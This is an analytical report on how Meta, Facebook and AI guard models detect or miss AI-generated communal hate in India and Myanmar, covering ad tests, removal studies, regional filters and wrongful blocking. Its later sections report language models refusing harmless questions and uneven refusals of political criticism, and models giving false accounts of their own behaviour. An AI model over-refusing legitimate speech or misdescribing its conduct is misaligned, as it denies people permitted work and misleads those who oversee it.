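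The approval rate only partly measures how often communal hate was missed. Several of the approved adverts called for burning Muslims or described them as invaders, but two claimed that voting machines were being destroyed and called for an uprising, and another concerned a politician's supposed plan to end affirmative action for oppressed castes. The adverts may not all be independent, because Ekō reworked some rejected adverts and got at least one approved, but does not make clear whether the 22 include such versions.

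The test is also weak evidence about image detection. Many of the adverts had explicit text, so a good text filter could have rejected them without analysing the images. The images did test Meta's promise to detect and label AI-generated content, and Meta labelled none of them.

Meta replied by asking Ekō for details of any content that might break its rules, so that it could investigate. It pointed to its authorisation process for political advertisers and said it removes violating adverts when it finds them, whether or not AI made them. Meta can also review an advert again after it goes live. Ekō and Global Witness withdrew their adverts before publication, so their tests couldn't measure whether later checks or users' reports would have caught them. Later checks would limit how long a call to burn Muslims stayed online, but some people would already have seen it.

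### A similar test in Germany

Neither test included Western hate content for comparison. The closest comparison is another Ekō test, run just before Germany's election in February 2025. Heise online's *Before the election* reports that the group submitted ten extremist adverts with AI-generated pictures of violent scenes, including burning synagogues and a gas chamber. Meta approved five. Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany* reports that X approved all ten.

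Meta approved 50% of the German adverts and 74% of the Indian ones. Chance could easily explain this apparent regional gap of 24 percentage points, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to +60 points. The German test also took place after Meta relaxed its enforcement, and the adverts were not matched for severity. If Meta rejected some of the German adverts under its political rules, its content rules stopped fewer than half of them.

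The filter approved half of a set of adverts with pictures such as burning synagogues, so it fails on some of the most recognisable hate imagery in Europe. Much of the Indian result may therefore be due to a weakness unrelated to India.

### AI-generated hate on Indian accounts

Test adverts measure how a filter responds to material that researchers chose. To study hateful pictures that people had posted, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate collected 1,326 AI-generated anti-Muslim posts from 297 public accounts on X, Instagram and Facebook. The posts are in Hindi and English and date from May 2023 to May 2025.

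Most of the posts fell into four themes: conspiracy theories, dehumanising or exclusionary messages, sexualised pictures of Muslim women, and pictures that made violence look attractive. In March 2025, for example, many accounts copied the soft, cartoonish style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, which can make a violent scene look charming. A filter that relies on detecting realistic blood or weapons might well miss such a picture.

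The study reports that 187 posts were flagged to the platforms for breaking their rules. At the time of writing, the platforms had removed one, on X. This response rate is dismal, but it doesn't show how often the platforms' filters miss such posts, because posts that a filter had blocked at upload or deleted within minutes could not have entered the collection.

The Center gives two very different totals for engagement, depending on whether it counts views.

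| Platform | Posts | Likes, comments and shares | Published total including views |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 509 | 772,400 | 24.9 million |
| Instagram | 462 | 1.8 million | 2.32 million |
| Facebook | 355 | 143,200 | 152,100 |
| All three | 1,326 | About 2.7 million | 27.3 million |

About 24.5 million of the 27.3 million engagements are views. Because the published view counts come almost entirely from X, likes, comments and shares are the better basis for comparing platforms. Instagram accounts for about two-thirds of these, although X accounts for about 91% of all engagements when views are included.

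Counting views also affects how the themes compare. The Center reports that sexualised pictures of Muslim women received the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. This is more than all the likes, comments and shares in the collection combined, so the figure must include views. The theme may have ranked first partly because more of its posts were on X.

Neither total measures how common such pictures are in India, because the researchers chose accounts that regularly posted hate and had large followings. This is a sensible way to find examples, but the hateful share of these accounts' posts can't be used to estimate the hateful share of all Indian posts. Estimating that share would take a random sample of posts, or better, of views, which only the platforms can easily draw.

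### A year of posts in Myanmar

Human Rights Myanmar tracked the 232 hateful Facebook posts it collected between August 2025 and July 2026. Its monitors watched each post for a month without intervening. They then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report every post still online, and appealed every rejected report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before the monitors reported anything | 132 | 100 |
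| After the monitors' reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

Facebook seems to moderate Burmese content better than the 2022 adverts suggested. More than half of the posts disappeared within a month, although the monitors could not tell whether Facebook's filters had found them, other users had reported them or the people who posted them had deleted them. Facebook also had a month to act on these posts, whereas it decided on the adverts before publication. Like the Indian collection, this one leaves out posts that Facebook blocked immediately, and the monitors also excluded the most dangerous posts.

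Facebook accepted three of the 100 reports on posts, rejected 89 and never decided on the other eight. Thirteen appeals succeeded, which suggests that at least some of the original rejections were mistakes by Facebook's own standards.

Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the monitors submitted them, and most rejected appeals took exactly 156 hours. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline before anyone has assessed them, but acknowledges that batch processing could also explain the pattern. Facebook could settle the question by publishing how many reports it closes without an assessment.

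The monitors applied international human rights law rather than Facebook's rules, so Facebook might reasonably consider some of the 84 remaining posts acceptable. Human Rights Myanmar replies that its threshold is generally higher than Facebook's, so a post that meets it should usually also break Facebook's rules. This argument is persuasive for slurs and dehumanising comparisons, but less so for accusations of collective guilt, which are harder to distinguish from harsh political criticism.

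In the first month, Facebook posts with slurs or mockery and posts that accused a whole group of crime or terrorism disappeared at the same rate, 59%. Such accusations are close to fear speech, which ordinary hate classifiers often miss. The matching rates may be misleading, because many posts contained both a slur and an accusation, and the slur alone could have led to removal. The rate for posts with fabricated events or quotations was lower, at 47%. The published results do not separate pictures from text.

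Telegram was harder to assess. Its users can report posts but don't learn whether anyone has reviewed the report, and there is no comparable appeals process. For Pakistan, *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the internet rights network APC, reports that many abusive and violent Urdu posts stay online after users report them. It gives no count or removal rate, so the claim can't be compared with the results from Myanmar.

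### Why hateful posts stay up

A hateful picture can stay online because the filter missed it, the platform's rules allow it, nobody had time to review it, or removing it would offend powerful people. These reasons look the same from outside. The table lists possible ways for a platform, or researchers with access to its records, to tell them apart.

| Reason | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
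| Not detected | The filter gave the post a low score, but a reviewer who knows the conflict finds a clear violation |
| Detected but allowed | A reviewer understands the post and decides that it breaks no rule |
| Understaffed review | The report waits or expires, but a reviewer who reads the post removes it |
| Political reluctance | A politician's post stays up, but the same post from an ordinary user comes down |

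The best explanation for the approved adverts is that Facebook's checks failed to detect the hate in them. Its rules plainly forbade calls to kill or burn people, and it relies mainly on automated tools to check adverts. Political reluctance to enforce the rules probably played little part in the Indian test, because the adverts came from new dummy accounts outside India that belonged to nobody important.

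Detection failures alone can't explain cases in which Meta examined the content and found it acceptable, as it did with the pictures BOOM sent it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes a fake video of a local politician in Britain that Meta had also decided to leave up. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned the decision.

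The policy change of January 2025 falls between these two explanations. A filter may be able to recognise a post as hateful, but if Meta chooses to focus its automated systems on more serious violations, the post can stay up until somebody complains.

A shortage of reviewers would explain the eight unanswered reports in Myanmar and, if Human Rights Myanmar is right about deadlines, many of the rejections too. In 2022 Meta refused to tell the Associated Press how many of its moderators could read Burmese. APC reports that the company announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, including in the teams that handle harmful content, and that it reportedly plans to hand 90% of moderation to AI. If the new systems process Burmese and Bengali as well as Meta suggests, they could clear the backlog. But they would be reviewing reports about posts that other automated systems had already let through, and might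 well make the same mistakes.

India's government has also objected to relying on AI, though for a different reason. In August 2026, it told Meta to keep humans involved, warning that keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts, according to Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks* reports that officials also asked for a better understanding of Indian languages. Reviewers who know those languages could restore harmless posts as well as remove hateful ones.

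The evidence for political reluctance comes mainly from India. A 2020 Wall Street Journal investigation, cited by APC, found that Meta had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from the governing BJP. One had promoted violence against Rohingya refugees and urged people to vandalise mosques. India is Meta's largest market, so the company has a commercial reason to avoid a quarrel with its government. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate found that Hindu nationalist news outlets, including OpIndia and Sudarshan News, were central to producing and spreading AI-generated hate. Removing a news outlet's pictures is likely to cause more political trouble than removing an anonymous user's.

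Meta has banned Myanmar's military and has much less to gain from pleasing the government there than in India, yet more than a third of the posts in the Myanmar study stayed up after reports and appeals. Hateful posts evidently survive even without political reluctance to remove them, though such reluctance may protect certain accounts in India.

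## Tested remedies and wrongful blocking

Most remedies with published results try to improve detection, which helps only if a platform's rules forbid the hateful content. Researchers have trained guard models on regional data and have given general models written policies to apply. Facebook tried a much cruder remedy in Myanmar in 2017, when it removed posts containing one particular word. All of these remedies can also block harmless content.

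### Guard models trained for the region

*SEA-Guard* describes three guard models, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, for English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native annotators are scarce, so language models wrote and labelled the training data. A program chose a country, a cultural topic, a type of prompt and an intended label, favouring combinations that still had few examples. One model turned each combination into guidelines like those for human annotators, and another wrote prompts in the voice of an invented local person. The country matters because neighbouring countries can have different norms. At the Songkran festival, for instance, a Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the beginning in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

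A model judged each item ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). Items with an average score below 0.33 were labeled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and the rest sensitive. The team then discarded items that a simple word-counting program could label with confidence, which left about 870,000 samples per language. Removing these items should make the guard model less likely to treat the name of a religious group as evidence of harm.

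The table compares the largest SEA-Guard model with general filters on SEA-SafeguardBench's cultural prompts in the regional languages. The scores are AUPRC, and random guessing would score about 50 on the in-the-wild prompts and 22 on the content generation prompts.

| Filter | In-the-wild | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 99.0 | 61.7 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 96.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 98.0 | 47.6 |
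| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 95.6 | 44.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 86.4 | 40.3 |

SEA-Guard outperforms most of these filters by a wide margin on the content generation prompts, which depend on local norms and taboos. ShieldGemma came within 2.3 points, but it is more than twice the size and did much worse at judging chatbots' replies (58.2, compared with SEA-Guard's 73.2). Two of SEA-Guard's developers, Tasawong and Ngui, also worked on the benchmark, which uses the same three labels as SEA-Guard. Some of SEA-Guard's advantage may therefore come from learning one research group's idea of harm.

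SEA-Guard's developers left out general safety data because adding it in early experiments made the model worse at cultural content. The model still did well on general prompts, scoring 93.6 in the regional languages, compared with 91.0 for Qwen3Guard.

SEA-Guard can process pictures, although its safety training used only text. On VSCBench, an English collection of pictures and text, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.7 and its base model about 68. On the prompts in another collection, MSSBench-Chat, it scored 52 and its competitors about 50, so none did well. Training on text seems to help somewhat with pictures, but all the picture tests were in English and none was designed to measure communal hate.

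Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, took a cheaper approach for South Asia. They used Google Translate to translate an existing safety dataset into ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. Each language has about 25,000 training items, which include items about general harms, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and "culture-adaptive" items about subjects such as religion and caste. They used this data to adapt a small Google model, Gemma 3.

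IndicGuard's F1 score averaged 0.88 for both prompts and replies, but on the culture-adaptive items it was 0.85 for prompts and 0.82 for replies. The model beat CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model, by about 0.056 on average.

Bramhecha and colleagues also tested six languages left out of the training data: Assamese, Dogri, Maithili, Konkani, Nepali and Sanskrit. F1 scores for prompts ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. Such transfer is useful for languages with little safety data of their own. But all six are related to Hindi, and five are usually written in the same script, so the results may not carry over to Burmese or Khmer.

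The published results don't support the claim that IndicGuard never blocks harmless prompts. Bramhecha and colleagues report a wrongful blocking rate of 0% on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. Their percentages add up only if a single one of the 450 prompts counted as safe, but the standard set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts, so if the researchers ran the standard set, it must have flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe prompts, or 25%.

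### Codes that the generator does not know

Synthetic training data is unlikely to contain a code that the generating model hasn't learned. For example, a model that hasn't learned what a 969 sticker means in Myanmar would be unlikely to write a hateful request about one. If it wrote one by chance, a labelling model with the same gap would probably mark it safe, and the guard model would learn to treat the sticker as harmless. Collecting ten judgments instead of one wouldn't correct the error if the same gap affected them all.

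The human checks on *SEA-Guard* could not reveal this problem, because reviewers saw only what the models had written. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 samples each and rated 8.2% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of these were in Burmese. Four of the reviewers were Burmese, so if nobody's samples overlapped, at least a third of the Burmese samples they reviewed were poor. This is a serious weakness, because Burmese is the language of the anti-Rohingya campaigns. A simple way to find gaps would be to search the data for symbols that local monitors have documented, and workshops like those in Karnataka and Punjab could supply missing examples.

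A related problem is that translation can't produce insults that only speakers of the target language use. IndicGuard's culture-adaptive items were originally in Hindi, and a caste insult translated from Hindi into Tamil is still a north Indian insult.

Neither project published a separate score for communal hate in its main results. SEA-Guard's data covers 53 cultural topics, including food and festivals, and its developers' main example of a harmful cultural prompt assumes all Indonesians are Muslim. A model could improve a lot on such prompts without getting better at recognising a call to attack a mosque. IndicGuard's culture-adaptive items are closer to communal hate, but they mix it with other harms. Regional training clearly helps with regional safety in general, but its effect on detecting communal hate is unknown.

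### Written policies at run time

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that guard models with fixed categories, such as Llama Guard, need retraining when the categories change substantially. An operator can instead give a model the rules each time it checks something. The rules could say that cauliflower fields sometimes allude to the massacre at Logain, that the filter should block them in posts that also refer to Muslims or riots, and that farming, cooking and news reports are allowed. The model would read these rules together with the picture and its caption. If the coded imagery changed, the operator would only have to edit the rules.

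*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard model for text and pictures that accepts such a policy, including descriptions of permitted content. The model can give a quick verdict or first explain which categories the content violates.

Supplying facts may help. In the study by Dipto and colleagues, background notes improved models' explanations of South Asian memes, and Jang and colleagues found that a judge model rated coded scenes as more harmful when given information about the region. Merely telling GPT-4o to consider local norms made it slightly worse. Tests on Bengali memes showed that writing the instructions in the local language is also unreliable.

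But a written policy can't supply all the context a filter needs. Ashok Singhal's post mentioned neither Muslims nor riots, so the policy above would miss it. Adding "Bihar" to the rule might catch the post but could also block a Bihar farmer's advertisement for vegetables. The filter would still need information about who posted the picture and when.

The model also has to follow the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models the same picture under different policies. For example, a school policy might forbid a toy gun that a gaming policy allows. The correct answers came from fixed rules applied to three models' descriptions of each picture's visible features. In the table, a pair of decisions counts as correct only if the model blocks the picture under one policy and allows it under the other. Guessing would get half the single decisions right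 and a quarter of the pairs. The results are for policies that the researchers' own model had not seen in training.

| Model | Single decisions correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 50.7% | 1.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 69.9% | 70.4% |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 almost always gave the same answer whichever policy they received, so giving them a careful definition of communal hate would probably change little. Song and colleagues got better results by training their own model on matched pairs in which the picture stayed the same and only the rule changed.

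Their test measures how well a model follows rules about visible features, which is easier than detecting coded hate. The hate symbols it names are swastikas, SS runes, Klan symbols and Confederate flags. Some of its policies on violence and hate exempt news and historical records, but none exempts religious use, so a model that followed them literally could block a Hindu or Jain swastika. Most of the policies are in English.

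### Instructions compared with examples

An operator can also show a model earlier decisions instead of describing the rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts that the researchers had labelled themselves. The instructions included Bluesky's category definitions, its reasons for having the categories and detailed rules about what each one covers. The examples worked best when they consisted of ten typical posts from each forbidden category and ten safe posts.

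On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22. The published scores are consistent with only 24 of the posts being harmful. Gemini would have caught 16 of them with either method and wrongly flagged one more harmless post when it had examples. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is therefore meaningless, but the large improvement over Bluesky's system is probably real.

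The methods differ much more in speed and price. Adding examples made the open model Gemma 4 more than six times slower, because it had to process many extra pictures for every post. It also made labelling with Gemini and GPT-5.6 roughly three times as expensive.

Similar examples can also make a filter flag too much, as happened when the researchers gave models the banned examples that most resembled each new post. A filter given ten hateful cauliflower memes before every picture of a vegetable might likewise flag harmless pictures. Detailed instructions, by contrast, roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, compared with category definitions alone.

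Models may not use every rule in a long policy. Bluesky's policy contained 177 rules. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to justify their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, 40% of the rules never appeared in either model's justifications. Some of those rules may not have applied to these posts, but an operator who adds a paragraph about Logain to a long policy should still test whether the model uses it.

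The Bluesky test included pictures but had no separate set of hate images from South or Southeast Asia, and Song and colleagues' main results don't report on such images separately either. Written policies are a promising way to supply regional knowledge, but their effect on how filters handle regional hate imagery has not been tested.

### Facebook's removal of "kalar"

In May 2017, Facebook users in Myanmar found that posts containing the word "kalar" were disappearing. The word traditionally refers to people of Indian origin, but ultranationalists had made it a common insult for Muslims, especially the Rohingya. It also forms part of unrelated words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists the Burmese for chair ("kalar htaing"), split pea ("kalar pae"), camel ("kalar oat") and curtain ("kalarkaar"). Burmese doesn't consistently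 put spaces between words, so a program can't simply search for "kalar" as a separate word.

EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* reports that Facebook suspended one man for a joke about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair. When Aung Kaung Myat warned his friends that Facebook was deleting posts containing an anti-Muslim slur, Facebook deleted his warning and stopped him from posting for 24 hours. It also removed a post that criticised extreme nationalism and religious fundamentalism. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* reports that Facebook temporarily barred dozens of users.

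Angry users also blamed local technologists who had been helping Facebook find dangerous posts, according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. A badly designed filter can therefore drive away people who could help improve it.

One user suggested that Facebook check the neighbouring characters, so that the filter would recognise words such as "chair". This would have spared the soup joke but not Aung Kaung Myat's warning, which mentioned the slur to discuss it. To allow that post, a filter has to distinguish using an insult from discussing one.

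In June 2017, *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017) set out a narrower rule, under which Facebook would remove "kalar" when someone used it to attack a person or group but allow harmless uses. Allan, a Facebook vice-president, admitted that the company had recently had trouble enforcing this rule but said it had since got it right. It is unclear whether Facebook had ever intended a complete ban, because a crude filter enforcing the narrower rule would have deleted the same posts. EFF later wrote that Facebook often removed posts containing the word regardless of context.

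Allan did not say how many hateful or harmless posts the filter removed, so readers cannot calculate either of its error rates. If Facebook had judged the filter only by the share of hateful uses of "kalar" that it caught, a complete ban on the word would have scored 100%, however many harmless posts it removed.

Meta has since become more careful about its word lists. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, updated in 2023, regional teams collect at least 50 posts containing a term before the company lists it as a slur. The company reviews the lists every year and allows people to report, discuss or condemn a slur, or use the word in another sense. But if the context is unclear, reviewers tend to remove the post. The 50-post requirement should prevent some hasty bans, but a new code word has to spread before Meta can list it.

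### The case against wider filters

The "kalar" case shows how a filter can silence people who oppose hate. Allan describes a similar mistake in the United States, where Facebook removed a post by the activist Shaun King that shared racist hate mail he had received.

Journalists face the same risk. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* describes how later efforts to remove hate speech affected several Myanmar news outlets. Filters can also block religious displays, such as a Hindu swastika, and questions unrelated to hate. Llama 4 blocked nearly a quarter of the harmless questions in Telugu. Members of the minorities that a filter is meant to protect may lose the most from such errors, since they have the most reason to document abuse.

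A wider filter could also shield governments from criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that models already refuse some political criticism, and do so unevenly. The Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Cambodia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Japan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

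| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws did not apply. The models were therefore more likely to refuse a Sydney user's request for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand than for one criticising the king of the United Kingdom. For several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, the figures in the Board's text conflict with those in one of its tables, so the overall rates are more reliable than a ranking of models.

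The results are good evidence that refusals can track political power, but they don't show why. Developers may have restricted the models deliberately, or the models may have learned from training data that some subjects are dangerous. Taiwan allows political criticism, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's own laws can't explain that difference, though its dispute with China might.

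The Board asked models for criticism of authorities, not attacks on religious or ethnic groups. It wrote all its requests in English and switched off the cloud companies' content filters, so it did not test hate filters. When it asked for content that justified or satirised violence against the authorities, the models refused more than 90% of the time for both groups of places. They treated the two groups much more evenly on explicit violence than on ordinary criticism.

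This risk still applies to regional guard models. *SEA-Guard* is meant to reflect local regulations as well as values. If its training data included Thailand's laws on insulting the monarchy as a safety norm, the model could learn to block criticism of the king along with hate against minorities. The published results don't show whether this happened.

These objections are decisive against banning words outright and against vague categories such as "offensive to local culture". They are much weaker against removing explicit calls to kill or burn people, which Facebook approved in test adverts. A filter that removed those calls would block very little legitimate speech if it allowed people to quote them in order to condemn them.

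### Who should define regional hate

A technology company in California may not know that a picture of a cauliflower can be hate imagery in Bihar. A government may know this but may also benefit from labelling its critics hateful. Local annotators know the context, but settling labels by majority vote can reproduce the majority's prejudices.

Meta removed an Instagram post that listed Arabic slurs to reclaim them, and later restored it. In its decision on the case, the Oversight Board warned that Meta could not write good slur lists without regularly consulting the targeted minorities in each country. In another case, about a word whose ethnic overtones vary, the Board called for people from the country concerned to help choose and audit the slurs on Meta's lists.

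Targeted people are often the first to recognise a threat, but giving each community a veto would also cause problems. Some believers consider a joke about a religious leader hate against everyone who shares their faith, while others see it as legitimate criticism. The Hindu nationalists who objected to the Tanishq advertisement also said they were defending their community.

It would help to ask reviewers two separate questions. The first is what a post means and whom it targets, and answers from people in the targeted community should carry particular weight. The second is whether the post breaks a published rule, which a panel from several communities would decide. For a "love jihad" poster in India, that panel might include Muslims, Hindus of different castes and Christians. If its members agreed on the poster's meaning but not on removal, the company would know that the dispute was about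 its rules.

If companies published their definition of hate and its exceptions, outsiders could check whether they apply it equally. Companies could keep their full lists of codes private and let independent reviewers inspect them in confidence. Meta's internal instructions for its own reviewers are only in English. Meta argues that translations would quickly fall out of date, but keeping the instructions only in English makes it harder for local experts to spot mistakes.

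### Appeals and both kinds of error

An appeal can correct a filter's wrong decision only if the user learns about the decision and the reason for it. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the jurisdiction and restriction involved. A model's own explanation isn't enough, because several models generated replies to the Board saying that they never criticised named leaders, and then generated criticism of leaders of permissive countries.

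Some filters can't give even a basic reason for blocking a request. WildGuard, a guard model examined in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), reports whether a request is harmful but not which category of harm it found. Someone whose picture of a temple was blocked would not know whether the filter had misclassified it as Nazi imagery or as something else. A filter that names the rule gives the user something specific to challenge, although the stated reason may not reflect how the model made its decision.

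Appeals also rely on users to contest wrongful blocks, and many will give up. Companies therefore need to look for wrongful blocking themselves and publish its rate alongside the miss rate, both measured at the threshold they use in practice. As with religious swastikas, an overall average could hide errors on news reports and counter-speech, so each would need its own test set in each language.

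Meta has resisted a similar proposal. The Oversight Board asked it to measure how accurately its reviewers apply the exceptions to its hate speech rules, because wrongly removing posts about human rights violations does particular harm. Meta replied that it had no easy way to find a sample of such posts. The Board answered that Meta could solve this by focusing on the exceptions already in its rules and making it a priority to find examples.
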